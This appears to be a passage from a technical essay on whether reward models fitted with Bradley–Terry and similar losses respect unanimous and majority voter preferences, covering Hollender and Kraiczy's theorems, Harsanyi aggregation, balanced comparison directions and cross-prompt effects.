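Reward models rarely use polynomials, but they commonly use a small neural network on top of a language model. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training language models with a learned reward, describes a typical example. A frozen Llama model with a billion parameters produces 2,048 features, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, turns them into a score.

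Hollender and Kraiczy study the same kind of network with two input features and w hidden units:

r(x, y) = t + Σ vᵢ · max(0, pᵢx + qᵢy + sᵢ)

Each unit contributes nothing on one side of a line and a constant slope on the other, so the reward is a surface made of flat pieces, with folds along at most w lines. Theorem 3 makes the same assumptions about the loss as Theorem 1. For every width w of at least 2, there is a finite bound W such that minimising the loss over networks with all parameters between −W and W fails PO. The bound guarantees that a best network exists and that the set of best networks changes gradually when a candidate moves. The proof works for any sufficiently large W, though how far the candidate moves may have to depend on W.

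As before, the voters agree on only one pair of candidates, and the proof starts with those two at the same point. It again finds the best free scores first and then chooses the positions, but here the target reward is a folded surface that needs all w units. The surface depends only on x + y and has w strips, each steeper than the one before.

The proof then places enough candidates in each strip that any competing network must match the strip's slope somewhere in it. The folds of a width-w network divide the plane into at most 1 + w + w(w − 1)/2 regions. Each strip holds three times that many candidates, no three of them on a line, so at least three must fall in the same region of the competing network. The network is flat on that region, and three points that are not on a line determine a flat surface, so its slope there must be the strip's slope.

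Passing through w different slopes takes at least w − 1 folds, so the network has at most one spare fold. The agreed pair lies between the first strip's candidates and the origin, and the scores fix the reward at both ends of this stretch. A single extra fold there would make the reward miss its fixed value at one end, and correcting this would take a second extra fold. Every optimal network therefore equals −x − y near the pair, up to a constant. If one of the two candidates moves by δ in x and 2δ in y, all the voters prefer it, but its reward falls by about 3δ.

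Theorem 3 concerns PO alone. (The profile does have a majority ranking that the fit breaks, so the reasoning that Hollender and Kraiczy use for PMC with polynomials appears to carry over, but they do not claim this.)

### Fixing the model before the data

Both proofs choose the candidates after fixing the capacity of the reward. A slightly richer reward can escape the same example. Take the eight candidates from the quadratic case and allow cubics. The polynomial

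(x + y)(2x + y − 1)(2x + y − 2)

is zero at c1 and at all six candidates on the two lines, but about 4δ at c0. Adding it to −x − y raises c0 from −2δ to about 2δ and leaves the other seven scores unchanged. In fact, cubics can give these eight candidates any scores at all, so the best cubic ranks them exactly as Borda does and satisfies PO. To defeat cubics, the proof needs a new list of 14 candidates.

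The same holds for networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) proves that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can take any values on n points with d features. The construction against width 2 has 27 candidates, so a network with 56 weights could give them any scores. A large enough network therefore exists for every finite list of candidates, though no fixed network is safe on every list.

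At width 512, the proof uses about 202 million candidates, far more than ordinary data contains. The developers in *OR Else* trained their width-512 network on 8,000 pairs, which contain at most 16,000 responses. For 16,000 points with 2,048 features, the 2016 theorem requires about 34,000 weights, and their network has about a million. The comparison is loose because the theorem's network has a different shape, but a shortage of parameters is unlikely to have been the main constraint.

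Although this network had enough parameters to fit every score, it ranked only 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly after three passes through the data. A trained network can reverse a unanimous preference for reasons that neither theorem describes, such as stopping training early or finding a poor solution.

Free scores are not a complete remedy either, because the argument for PO assumes that the data cover the pairs evenly. Suppose 100 voters rank three candidates a, b, c and another 100 rank them c, a, b. All 200 prefer a to b. A developer asks the first group only about b and c, and the second group only about c and a, except that one voter also compares a with b. The data then contain 100 wins for b over c, 100 for c over a, and one for a over b. The best free Bradley–Terry scores put b about 9.2 above a, reversing a unanimous preference even though the reward is unrestricted.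 Noothigattu and colleagues use a similar cycle to argue that one-sided results on a single pair should not be decisive. Their guarantee for free scores does not apply here, because a does worse than b against c.

### Deeper networks and trained embeddings

Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, without proof, that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on a frozen embedding, and to transformers of any fixed architecture, given the same kinds of loss and suitable bounds on the parameters.

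The conjecture is plausible because a fixed architecture has limited capacity, which a long enough list of candidates could exceed. But the proof would have to be quite different, because Theorem 3 relies on counting folds, which are much harder to track through several layers. A transformer that reads text raises another difficulty, because the existing proofs bring two candidates arbitrarily close together, which is impossible for two different texts of limited length.

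Large reward models usually fall outside both theorems because, as Halpern and colleagues note, developers often train the embedding together with the last layer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a public collection of human preference data, starts from a language model with 70 billion parameters and adds a layer that produces a single score. Training that changes the features can separate two responses that a frozen embedding places close together.

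Such models also have a great deal of capacity. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, proved that transformers can memorise labels for N input sequences with a number of parameters that grows roughly as the square root of N. The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them. Still, the result suggests that a model with billions of parameters could give the responses in its training data almost any scores. If it could, and it reached the exact minimum of the loss on complete comparisons, it would satisfy PO on those responses.

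Developers don't normally train that far, because a model that memorises its training data may judge new responses badly. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained each model for a single pass, saved it every 20 steps and kept the version with the best accuracy on separate validation data. Hollender and Kraiczy likewise think that real training is unlikely to reach the unconstrained optimum. The theorems about exact minimisers therefore don't show whether these models satisfy the voting axioms.

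*HelpSteer3-Preference* also trains generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. It trains them by reinforcement learning instead of fitting scores with a Bradley–Terry loss, so the theorems do not apply to them.

For a developer with a frozen embedding, replacing a linear head with a polynomial or a small network does not guarantee PO if the developer fixes the degree or width before seeing the data, however large it is. Hollender and Kraiczy do not address the empirical question of whether the replacement makes reversals rarer. Researchers could start with the deliberation data that Nasipuri and colleagues used. They could fit a linear head, a small network and a fully trained model to the same votes, then count the reversals on questions held out from training.

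## Pareto optimality for every pair of points in the embedding space

A developer with a frozen embedding can also keep the linear reward and change the comparisons used to train it. Ge and colleagues define Pareto optimality only for pairs on the list. To find out what changing the comparisons could achieve, Hollender and Kraiczy first extend the definition to every pair of points in the embedding space.

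Suppose one voter has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), and the only listed candidates are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both voters prefer (1, 1). The parameter vector θ = (2, −1) gives (1, 1) a reward of 1 and (0, 0) a reward of 0, so θ satisfies PO. Now a new candidate appears at (0.1, 1). The first voter gives it a reward of 0.1 and the second gives it 1, so both prefer it to (0, 0). But θ gives it a reward of −0.8, which ranks it below (0, 0).

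A longer list of candidates helps only if it adds the right comparisons. Adding a thousand candidates on the diagonal through (0, 0) and (1, 1) would not rule out the vector (2, −1). Adding the candidate (0.1, 1) would rule out (2, −1) but not (11, −1).

A linear voter's choice between two candidates depends only on the comparison direction, which is the difference between their feature vectors, scaled to length one. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore state the axiom for directions:

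θ satisfies PO over the embedding space if θ · x > 0 for every direction x such that vᵢ · x > 0 for every voter i.

Here vᵢ is the vector of voter i. The condition also covers directions that don't appear in the data, so a θ that meets it respects every unanimous preference on any possible list, for any prompt.

### The cone of the voters' vectors

There is a simple test for this version of PO. Suppose the voters all prefer at least one direction. Then θ satisfies PO over the embedding space exactly when θ is not zero and

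θ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with every aᵢ ≥ 0.

The cone of the voters' vectors consists of all sums θ = Σ aᵢvᵢ in which every aᵢ ≥ 0. If every voter prefers x, then vᵢ · x > 0 for every i, so no term in the sum θ · x = Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · x) is negative. If θ is also nonzero, at least one aᵢ is positive, so θ · x > 0.

The other half of the proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. If θ lies outside the cone, the lemma gives a vector z with vᵢ · z ≥ 0 for every voter but θ · z < 0. Some voters may be indifferent about z, but adding a small multiple of a direction that all the voters prefer gives a vector that every voter strictly prefers. If the multiple is small enough, θ's dot product with the new vector is still negative, so θ disagrees with all the voters.

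In the example above, (2, −1) fails because it puts a weight of −1 on the second voter. The Bradley–Terry fit to the six-candidate example fails in the same way. That fit, about (0.42, 0.09), puts a weight of about 0.02 on the majority's vector, (1, 4), and −0.40 on the dissenter's, (−1, 0), so it counts the dissenter's preferences against a response. Of the two vectors that produced LCPO's ranking of those candidates, (1, 4) and (1, 2.1), only the first passes the test.

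The axiom requires nothing when there is no direction that all voters prefer, for example when two voters have exactly opposite vectors. This cannot happen when the voters' vectors are linearly independent, because some x then satisfies vᵢ · x = 1 for every voter i. With 2,048 features, up to 2,048 voters in general position therefore always agree on some pairs, though possibly very few. If all directions are equally likely, three voters with mutually perpendicular vectors agree on a quarter of all pairs, and twenty such voters agree on about one pair in 500,000.

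Given the cone, a direct way to satisfy the axiom is to estimate a vector for each voter and add the vectors with positive weights. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate vector for each of 2,387 annotators, using 15 features. The method needs a record of who gave each answer and enough answers from each voter, and errors in the estimated vectors can still move the sum outside the true cone. Developers usually fit one reward to all the answers together, and Hollender and Kraiczy look for a guarantee that holds in that case.

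### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

This result is closely related to a theorem about lotteries that John Harsanyi published in 1955. In his setting, each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does society. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, restates the conclusion that if society weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever all individuals do, then society's utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant, with no negative weights. If society only has to be indifferent whenever all individuals are, its utility is still a weighted sum plus a constant, but the weights can be negative. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's original proof contains a mistake, which prompted a series of later proofs.

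An expected utility is a linear reward whose features are the probabilities of the outcomes, so the two results have the same mathematical form. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of people's utilities when they study alignment.

Harsanyi derives linearity from axioms about choice under risk, where anyone can create a mixture of two outcomes by tossing a coin. Linear social choice instead assumes linearity in the embedding space, where there may be no text at the point halfway between two responses. PO over the whole space can therefore be stricter than a developer needs. A θ outside the cone does no harm if it never reverses a unanimous preference between two real responses.

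Neither theorem determines which weights to use. The vector (1, 0) passes the test although it is the first voter's own vector and gives the second voter no weight. It assigns equal rewards to (0, 1) and (0, 0), even though the second voter prefers (0, 1) and the first is indifferent. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) considers a stricter condition for merging two groups: if one group prefers an option and the other likes it at least as much as the alternative, the merged group must prefer it. Farkas' lemma then implies that both groups' utilities must get positive weight, which rules out copying one of them.

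With real data, θ will rarely lie exactly in the cone, so it matters what happens when θ falls slightly outside it. Nascimento proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this case that applies to linear rewards on any convex region of the embedding space. Suppose that whenever every voter likes x at least as much as y, the reward of x is at most ε below that of y. Then some weighted sum of the voters' rewards with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the reward everywhere in the region.

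For θ = (2, −1) on the square where both features run from 0 to 1, the worst violation is the move from (0, 0) to (0, 1), which lowers the reward by 1 although neither voter objects. The reward 2x₁ − x₂ is always within 1/2 of 2x₁ − 1/2, which puts a weight of 2 on the first voter and none on the second. ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, because doubling θ doubles ε without changing any ranking.

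### What a voter's answers imply about a new pair

A developer could try to enforce the axiom by working out which new comparisons the voters agree on. Linearity helps, because a voter who prefers the directions x and y must also prefer every sum of positive multiples of them. So, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out, a few answers determine the voter's preferences on a whole cone of directions.

The answers do not determine the voter's preferences outside that cone. Suppose a voter prefers both (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) to (0, 0). This voter must also prefer the sum of the two points, (1.2, 1.2), to (0, 0), but may or may not prefer (0.1, 1). A voter with the vector (1, 1) would give both answers and prefer (0.1, 1) to (0, 0). A voter with the vector (1, −0.15) would also give both answers, since the two rewards are 0.97 and 0.05, but would prefer (0, 0) to (0.1, 1), whose reward is −0.05.

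This again follows from Farkas' lemma, with the known directions in place of the voters. If a new direction is outside the cone generated by the known ones, some vector is consistent with every answer but gives a "no" for the new direction. The answers therefore imply a "yes" only for directions in the cone, and a "no" only for their negatives.

In a realistic embedding, this cone is extremely thin. If a voter has answered k questions, and k is smaller than the number of features, the answers determine preferences only within a subspace of at most k dimensions. A randomly chosen new direction has zero probability of lying in that subspace. With 2,048 features, each voter would have to answer at least 2,048 questions before their answers implied anything outside such a subspace. To know that the voters agree on a new direction, the developer would also need it to lie in every voter's cone.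 LCPO can use a list of the unanimous pairs among its candidates, but nobody can compile such a list for the whole embedding space from a few answers per person.

### Comparisons spread evenly over all directions

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a pooled fit can satisfy the axiom without such a list if the comparisons are balanced. In their idealised setting, the data cover every direction equally, every comparison has length one, and every voter judges all of them. Suppose also that at least two voters have different directions, and that the loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. Then, by their Theorem 4, every θ that minimises the total loss satisfies PO over the embedding space. The Bradley–Terry and exponential losses meet these conditions. The theorem as stated does not cover the hinge loss, which is not differentiable everywhere.

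The proof starts with a single voter, whose vector is v, and a fixed length for θ. The voter's preferences and the reward disagree on a wedge of directions between the hyperplanes perpendicular to v and θ. If v turns towards θ, the wedge narrows. For a direction that leaves the wedge, a reward gap of size m that went against the voter's preference now agrees with it, so the loss falls from ℓ(m) to ℓ(−m). All other directions keep the same loss. Because the data are distributed the same way in every direction, turning θ towards v has the same effect as turning v towards θ. For a given length of θ, a voter's loss therefore falls whenever θ turns towards that voter's vector.

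Now suppose that θ reverses a unanimous preference, so that every voter prefers x but θ · x < 0. Reflect θ in the hyperplane perpendicular to x:

θ′ = θ − 2(θ · x)x

The reflection has the same length as θ. For every voter,

vᵢ · θ′ = vᵢ · θ − 2(θ · x)(vᵢ · x)

and the last term raises the total because θ · x is negative and vᵢ · x is positive. The reflection is therefore closer in angle to every voter, which lowers every voter's loss, so θ was not optimal. (Hollender and Kraiczy turn θ towards x in a slightly different way, but a reflection is enough.) In the opening example, reflecting (2, −1) for the candidate at (0.1, 1) gives about (2.16, 0.58), which both voters like better.

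Three details complete the proof. If θ · x = 0, a nearby direction is also unanimous and θ reverses it. The optimum cannot be θ = 0, because a small step from zero towards x lowers every voter's loss. An optimum exists because two voters with different directions disagree on some comparisons, which limits the length of θ, as in the budget explanation of the six-candidate example. With balanced data, however, this limit does not favor any direction.

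For Bradley–Terry, we can find the direction of the optimum explicitly. Wojtowicz and colleagues use a condition that every optimal pooled fit meets. The sum of the comparison vectors, each multiplied by the predicted probability that its first candidate wins, must equal the same sum with the actual vote shares in place of the predicted probabilities. With balanced data, the predicted sum points along θ by symmetry, and the actual sum points along the average of the voters' vectors after scaling each to length one. So Bradley–Terry averages the voters' directions, weighting each group by its share of the votes.

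Suppose the voters in the six-candidate example had (1, 4) and (−1, 0) as their true vectors and judged balanced data instead of those 15 pairs. The fit would then point along (−0.26, 0.97). This vector ranks c′ above c, as all the voters want, but it gives a reward of 0.71 to b and 0.45 to a, although two of the three voters prefer a to b.

### Lengths that depend on direction

The theorem requires assumptions about the lengths of the comparisons as well as their directions. Hollender and Kraiczy note that the lengths can vary randomly, within bounds, as long as their distribution is the same for every direction and every voter. Their Proposition 1 shows that Bradley–Terry can fail when lengths depend on direction, even with two groups of voters in the plane and uniform directions. They used GPT-6 to complete the proof.

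In the proposition, the length of a comparison in each direction is the distance from the centre of an ellipse to its edge. Suppose the ellipse is twice as tall as it is wide, 55% of voters have the vector (1, 1), and the other 45% have a vector one degree short of the opposite direction. Both groups then prefer a narrow range of directions close to (−1, 1). With equal lengths, the Bradley–Terry fit would point along (0.65, 0.76), which is in the cone. With the elliptical lengths, the fit is about (0.13, 0.12), which gives (−1, 1) a slightly negative reward and reverses every unanimous preference.

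The candidates in a vertical comparison are farther apart, so a smaller weight on the second feature is enough to produce the reward gap that matches the votes. Fitting therefore lowers that weight and tilts θ away from (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is at the edge of the cone, even a small tilt puts θ outside it.

The two groups agree on only one pair in 180, so this example does not suggest that such failures are common. But it shows that a developer who balances the directions must also account for the lengths.

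### Majority preferences over the whole space

Hollender and Kraiczy extend PMC in the same way. A vector θ is pairwise majority consistent over the embedding space if θ · x > 0 for every direction x that a strict majority of voters prefer, and a rule satisfies PMC if it returns such a vector whenever one exists. Their Theorem 5 shows that, even with balanced data, any rule that minimises a loss meeting the conditions of Theorem 4 fails this version of PMC if the loss is also strictly convex.

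The proof uses two groups, one with the vector (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1). If the first group is larger, only (1, 0) and its positive multiples agree with the majority in every direction. When the groups are equal in size, the optimal θ points along (1, 1). The optimum changes continuously with the group sizes, so when the first group is only slightly larger, θ is still close to (1, 1) and far from (1, 0).

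When the first group has a share p of the votes, Bradley–Terry fits an average that points along (p, 1 − p), so it disagrees with the majority on some pairs unless the vote is unanimous. It disagrees on about 24% of all pairs when the votes split 51 to 49, and on about 3.5% when they split 90 to 10.

Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a defect, because PMC makes the output jump from one group's vector to the other's when a group's share passes one half. Their objection is stronger here than for a list of candidates. The majority's ranking of a list usually leaves a range of possible parameter vectors, some of which give the minority's concerns some weight on new responses, but its ranking of the whole space leaves only the majority's own direction. If the voters are helpfulness with 51% of the weight and harmlessness with 49%, and their vectors are perpendicular, PMC would require a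 reward that ignores harmlessness. A supporter of majority rule could reply that the average overrules 51% of the people on a quarter of all questions. That reply is more persuasive when the voters are people than when they are principles that a developer wants to balance.

PMC over the embedding space also rarely applies once there are more than two groups. For example, three voters could have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A different pair of voters then prefers each of the directions (1, 1, −3), (1, −3, 1) and (−3, 1, 1). A linear reward that favours all three directions must also favour their sum, (−1, −1, −1), which all three voters reject, so no θ is consistent with every majority.

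### Changing the comparisons in practice

Hollender and Kraiczy propose three practical steps based on Theorem 4. Developers can scale every difference between feature vectors to length one before computing the loss. They can look for gaps and imbalances in the directions, for instance with principal component analysis. And they can correct an imbalance by giving some comparisons more weight or, in the worst case, by collecting new ones.

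Scaling the differences is easy and can change the ranking. On the six candidates, it moves the Bradley–Terry fit from (0.42, 0.09) to about (0.27, 1.14), which is just inside the cone and puts c′ above c. Scaling keeps the short difference between c′ and c from reducing that comparison's influence on the fit, but it doesn't correct for how often each direction occurs. If the other 14 comparisons each appeared three times, the scaled fit would put c′ below c again.

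There is some evidence that the distance between embeddings matters in real reward models. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that under the Bradley–Terry loss, a pair of responses with similar embeddings changes the model less than a pair with distant ones, even when the model is equally wrong about both. Pairs that test reasoning, where a correct answer and a flawed one can look almost identical, had the smallest distances. The paper's remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight inversely proportional to the distance. In four training set-ups, it raised the average score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, by 1 to 2 percentage points and the reasoning score by 3 to 8.

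These results measure accuracy, not PO, and Xie and colleagues trained the embedding along with the linear head. NormBT also differs from the step Theorem 4 requires, because it reweights each comparison but leaves the original difference inside the loss. A longer difference therefore still produces a larger reward gap for the same θ. In the elliptical example, a linear reward trained with this weighting would still reverse the unanimous preferences.

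Principal component analysis measures how much the comparisons vary along each axis, so it can detect a serious imbalance but can also miss one. Suppose half of the comparisons point along the first feature and half along the second, all with length one. The analysis would find no imbalance. Suppose also that two thirds of the voters have the vector (1, 3) and the rest have (−1, −1). On each axis, two thirds prefer the positive direction, so Bradley–Terry returns θ = (0.69, 0.69). This θ gives the direction (−2, 1) a negative reward, even though all the voters prefer it.

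Weighting cannot add a direction that is missing from the data. Collecting more comparisons could, but developers choose texts rather than points in the embedding space, and they may not find two responses that differ in the needed direction. Halpern and colleagues describe a related scheme that gives less weight to responses in crowded parts of the space, so that near-copies do not distort the reward. Its guarantee applies to rewards that can score each response independently, and does not cover Pareto optimality for linear rewards. It also depends on the chosen embedding and distance measure.

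Whether data is "evenly spread" depends on the embedding in the same way. Suppose two equal groups have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). With balanced data, Bradley–Terry gives them equal weight. If the developer multiplies the second feature by 10 and then balances the data in the new coordinates, the second group's vector gets about 1.65 times the weight of the first group's. This changes the compromise between the groups, even though both rewards satisfy PO and no voter's opinion of any response has changed. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open whether an embedding has a natural standard for balancing the data.

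The paper also gives no bound on how many comparisons a developer would need, and names finding one as a next step. Theorem 4 is about a continuous spread of directions, which no finite data set provides. With fewer voters than features, an exact guarantee is probably unrealistic. For example, three principles in an embedding with 2,048 features have a cone of only three dimensions, and sampling error would almost certainly push θ out of it.

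A bound could still show that θ is close to the cone. Suppose θ is a combination of the voters' vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to A, plus an error vector of length E. If every voter gives a direction a reward of at least m, then θ gives it at least mA − E. The fit can therefore reverse a unanimous preference only if some voter's margin is below E/A. A finite-sample version of the theorem would need to show how quickly E/A shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

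## A disagreement on one prompt that reverses agreement on another

Theorem 4 treats every direction in the embedding alike, whichever prompts the two candidates come from. In practice, annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Halpern and colleagues list three kinds of generalisation, to new responses, new annotators and new prompts. The earlier constructions mostly concern new responses. New prompts raise a separate problem because one parameter vector has to score the responses to all of them, so a disagreement about the responses to one prompt can reverse a preference that every voter shares on another.

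### What cancels within a prompt

With ordinary data, each term of the Bradley–Terry loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt and subtracting 3 from the reward of every response to another therefore doesn't change any term. When the reward is linear, each term uses only the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as whether the prompt is in French, has the same value in both vectors, so it cancels.

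The data therefore don't determine the weight on such a feature. Gradient descent leaves it at its starting value, unless a penalty on large weights sets it to zero. Its value does no harm in the idealised version of later training, where a response's probability depends on its reward relative to the other responses to the same prompt, because a number added to all of those rewards cancels there too.

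The prompt can still affect which response wins, but only through features that describe the prompt and the response together. Suppose one feature measures brevity. Its weight is the same for every prompt, so if it makes short answers score higher when the request is for a summary, it also does so when the request is for a long story. Treating the two requests differently requires another feature, such as how well the length suits the request.

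Wojtowicz and colleagues also express each choice as the difference between two feature vectors for the same prompt, and they distinguish choices in training from choices in deployment. A reward can fail on new prompts when the responses differ in a direction that never varied between responses to the same training prompt. The training data did not determine the weight in that direction, but the weight now affects the ranking.

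### Axioms for one prompt at a time

Ge and colleagues put all prompt–response pairs in a single list of candidates, and their axioms apply to any two of them. Pareto optimality therefore applies even when comparing an answer to a tax question with a poem written for another prompt. Annotators don't make such comparisons, and many people wouldn't know which they prefer. Halpern and colleagues define unanimity only for responses to the same prompt.

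A reward fitted to ordinary data can break the wider axiom for an uninteresting reason. If the embedding has a feature that equals 1 for one prompt and 0 for another, weights of 10 and −10 on that feature fit the data equally well. But a weight of 10 can place every response to the first prompt above every response to the second, and a weight of −10 can do the reverse. If the voters unanimously prefer some response on the first prompt to some response on the second, the fit respects this only by chance.

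Limiting PO to pairs from the same prompt removes this problem, but the rules that failed before still fail. The six candidates in the counterexample to Bradley–Terry could all be responses to a single prompt, and so could the nine in the counterexample to every majority-only rule.

The limited version of PMC neither implies the original nor follows from it. It requires that if some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair of responses to the same prompt, the output does too. This requires less than the original because it leaves open how responses to different prompts compare, but it also applies more often. If responses to three different prompts form a Condorcet cycle, there is no complete majority ranking, so the original axiom requires nothing, while the limited version can still apply.

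LCPO would also need changes, because its Copeland scores count wins over responses to other prompts. Without votes between responses to different prompts, a response's score depends partly on how many responses its prompt has, and the proof that LCPO satisfies PMC no longer works.

It is natural to restrict PO over the embedding space to directions in which two responses to the same prompt can differ. If these directions fill a subspace, the cone test and the guarantee for uniform comparison directions both apply inside it, and the rest of θ doesn't affect how responses to the same prompt compare.

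### Two prompts and three voters

The responses to prompt A are the three candidates from the start of the six-candidate example, a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two voters have the vector (1, 4) and rank them a, b, c. The third has the vector (−1, 0) and ranks them c, b, a. Prompt B has two responses, and the first differs from the second by (−0.02, 0.01). Their positions in the embedding don't otherwise matter. All three voters prefer the first response, each by a reward difference of 0.02.

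Fitted to prompt A alone, Bradley–Terry returns the core optimum found earlier, about (0.47, 0), which ranks the responses in the majority's order: a, b, c. Fitted to prompt B alone, it ranks the unanimous favourite first, because no vote opposes that response.

Fitting Bradley–Terry to both prompts gives θ ≈ (0.42, 0.08). The ranking on prompt A stays the same, but on prompt B the response that every voter preferred now has a reward 0.0075 lower than the other's. The votes on prompt A caused this reversal, even though no one compared responses across the two prompts.

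We can trace the influence vote by vote. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) analyses how one training step on one comparison changes the reward of a response that the step did not involve. With a linear head on fixed features, the calculation is short. Let D be the winner's feature vector minus the loser's. A step of size s moves θ by s · q · D, where q is the probability that the current fit gives to the losing response. For another pair with difference d, on any prompt, the reward gap therefore changes by

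s · q · (D · d)

The sign of D · d determines whether a vote on one prompt helps or hurts a response on another. For prompt B, d is (−0.02, 0.01). A vote for a over b has D = (1, 0), so D · d is −0.02. The product is −0.01 for a vote for b over c and −0.03 for a over c. Every majority vote on prompt A therefore pushes the favourite on prompt B down, and every vote by the dissenter pushes it up. A vote on prompt B itself pushes the favourite up by only d · d = 0.0005.

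If training starts at θ = 0, where every q is one half, the dissenter's votes on prompt A cancel half of the majority's. The remaining gradient from prompt A is 40 times as large as the gradient from all three votes on prompt B. It shrinks as the fitted probabilities on prompt A approach the vote shares, but θ converges to a value that still gives the wrong order on prompt B.

With many prompts like A and many like B, the order on the B prompts is correct only if the B prompts outnumber the A prompts by more than five to one.

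The 0.0075 gap is tiny, but as in the six-candidate example, it grows with the distance between the responses' features. If the features of two responses to a third prompt differed by (−2, 1), the fitted reward would give the unanimous favourite only a 32% chance of winning.

### Stretching the short comparison

The scaling that Hollender and Kraiczy recommend would change prompt B's difference from (−0.02, 0.01) to about (−0.89, 0.45), which has length one. The table shows the fit for three lengths of prompt B's difference, with prompt A's differences unchanged. The last column uses the responses' original features because a deployed reward would score those.

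| Length of B's difference in the loss | Fitted θ | Rewards of a, b and c | Favourite's lead on prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (original) | (0.42, 0.08) | 0.92, 0.50, 0 | −0.0075 |
| 0.15 | (0.14, 0.56) | 0.84, 0.70, 0 | 0.0028 |
| 1 | (−0.53, 1.74) | 0.68, 1.21, 0 | 0.028 |

At length one, the order on prompt B is right. The new vector is a sum of the voters' vectors with positive weights, 0.43 on (1, 4) and 0.96 on (−1, 0), so it also matches unanimous preferences on every other prompt.

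But it ranks b above a on prompt A, where two of the three voters prefer a. Now the agreement on prompt B overrides the majority on prompt A. Since no vote opposes the favourite on prompt B, the loss keeps falling as the favourite's lead grows, and the fit widens that lead even though this puts a and b in the wrong order. Scaling the differences on prompt A to length one as well gives about (−0.40, 2.31), with the same error. Lengths between about 0.12 and 0.22 give the right order for every pair, but a developer would have to know the right orders already to choose such a length.

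The stretched fit does better on PO, which it satisfies and the original fit violates. Both fits violate PMC. Overriding a two-to-one vote is easier to defend than overriding three people who agree.

### Agreement and accuracy

Most tests of reward models report accuracy, the share of pairs on which the reward agrees with a single recorded label. Accuracy can fail to distinguish these two fits. Both match the majority's choice on three of the four pairs, but one is wrong on a unanimous pair and the other on a disputed pair. Seeing this difference requires several people's answers for each pair.

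Nasipuri and colleagues used deliberation data that contain such a record. Their experiment is a large version of the two-prompt example, with one θ for 500 questions. The linear Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs, or about 17 in a typical trial.

Sharing θ between questions is probably the main cause of the reversals. With 768 features and only four statements per question, a linear reward fitted to each question separately could give its statements any scores, provided their feature vectors are in general position. Each separate fit would then follow the Borda ranking and respect every unanimous preference. The reversals must therefore come from fitting all the questions together or from the experiment's limits on θ and the number of training steps. The reversal rate also rose steadily as the number of features fell from 768 to 150, and even 150 features are far more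 than one question needs. All these reversals are on the training data, so the rate on new questions is unknown.

### Asking annotators to compare across prompts

Developers could also collect the missing comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, and argue that comparisons across prompts give more accurate labels. They assume that every response has one true reward and that annotators are more often right when the gap between two rewards is wide. The gap tends to be wider between responses to different prompts, because some prompts get better responses than others.

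In one of the paper's cases, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, the same annotators would label about 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. Cross-prompt comparisons also produced better reward models in the paper's experiments, especially where the responses to each prompt were very similar to one another.

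This argument has two weak points. First, it assumes that for a given gap in reward, judging a recipe against a poem is no harder than judging one recipe against another. Second, the extra gap comes from differences between prompts, which later training ignores. A label that correctly records that one prompt got better responses than another does not directly help a model choose between two responses to the same prompt, though it can help indirectly by improving the estimated weight on a feature that also varies within prompts. The paper's own convergence result also counts against the argument, since it favours comparing candidates with similar rewards.

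*Reviving The Classics* (2025) adds that cross-prompt answers make sense if people judge every response on one common scale, but the reward may change so abruptly from prompt to prompt that what a model learns on some prompts helps little on others. This may happen when the subject changes, but a small rewording of a prompt should not cause it.

Neither paper measures agreement between annotators. Sun and colleagues treat a disagreement as an error about the true reward, so a two-to-one vote and a three-to-nil vote differ only in how much noise they contain. Cross-prompt comparisons cannot guarantee PO either, because the theorem of Ge and colleagues already allows voters to compare every pair of candidates, whichever prompts they belong to. Wider gaps could even make the problem worse if they come with longer differences between feature vectors, because a short unanimous comparison would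 then carry even less weight.

### When the prompt changes which response is best

*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adjust their judgments to the prompt. Each test case has four responses in different styles and a prompt tailored to each. In one case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a request to explain the term to teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts per case.

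If the features described only the response, the difference between any two responses would be the same under every prompt. A linear reward would then always rank the four responses in the same order, so it could put the right one first for only one style of prompt in four. For the reward to do better, the embedding has to record how well a response suits its prompt.

The reward models in the benchmark are not restricted to linear rewards on a frozen embedding. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 70% on average, with 73% on safety prompts and 66% on reasoning prompts. An older Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 averaged 65%. These scores measure accuracy against the response that each prompt was written to favour. Reward models therefore often fail to follow a change of prompt, but because every prompt has one intended answer, we can't tell from the scores whether the errors fall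 on pairs that people would dispute or on pairs where everyone would agree.

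## Choosing the embedding: what finer features gain and cost

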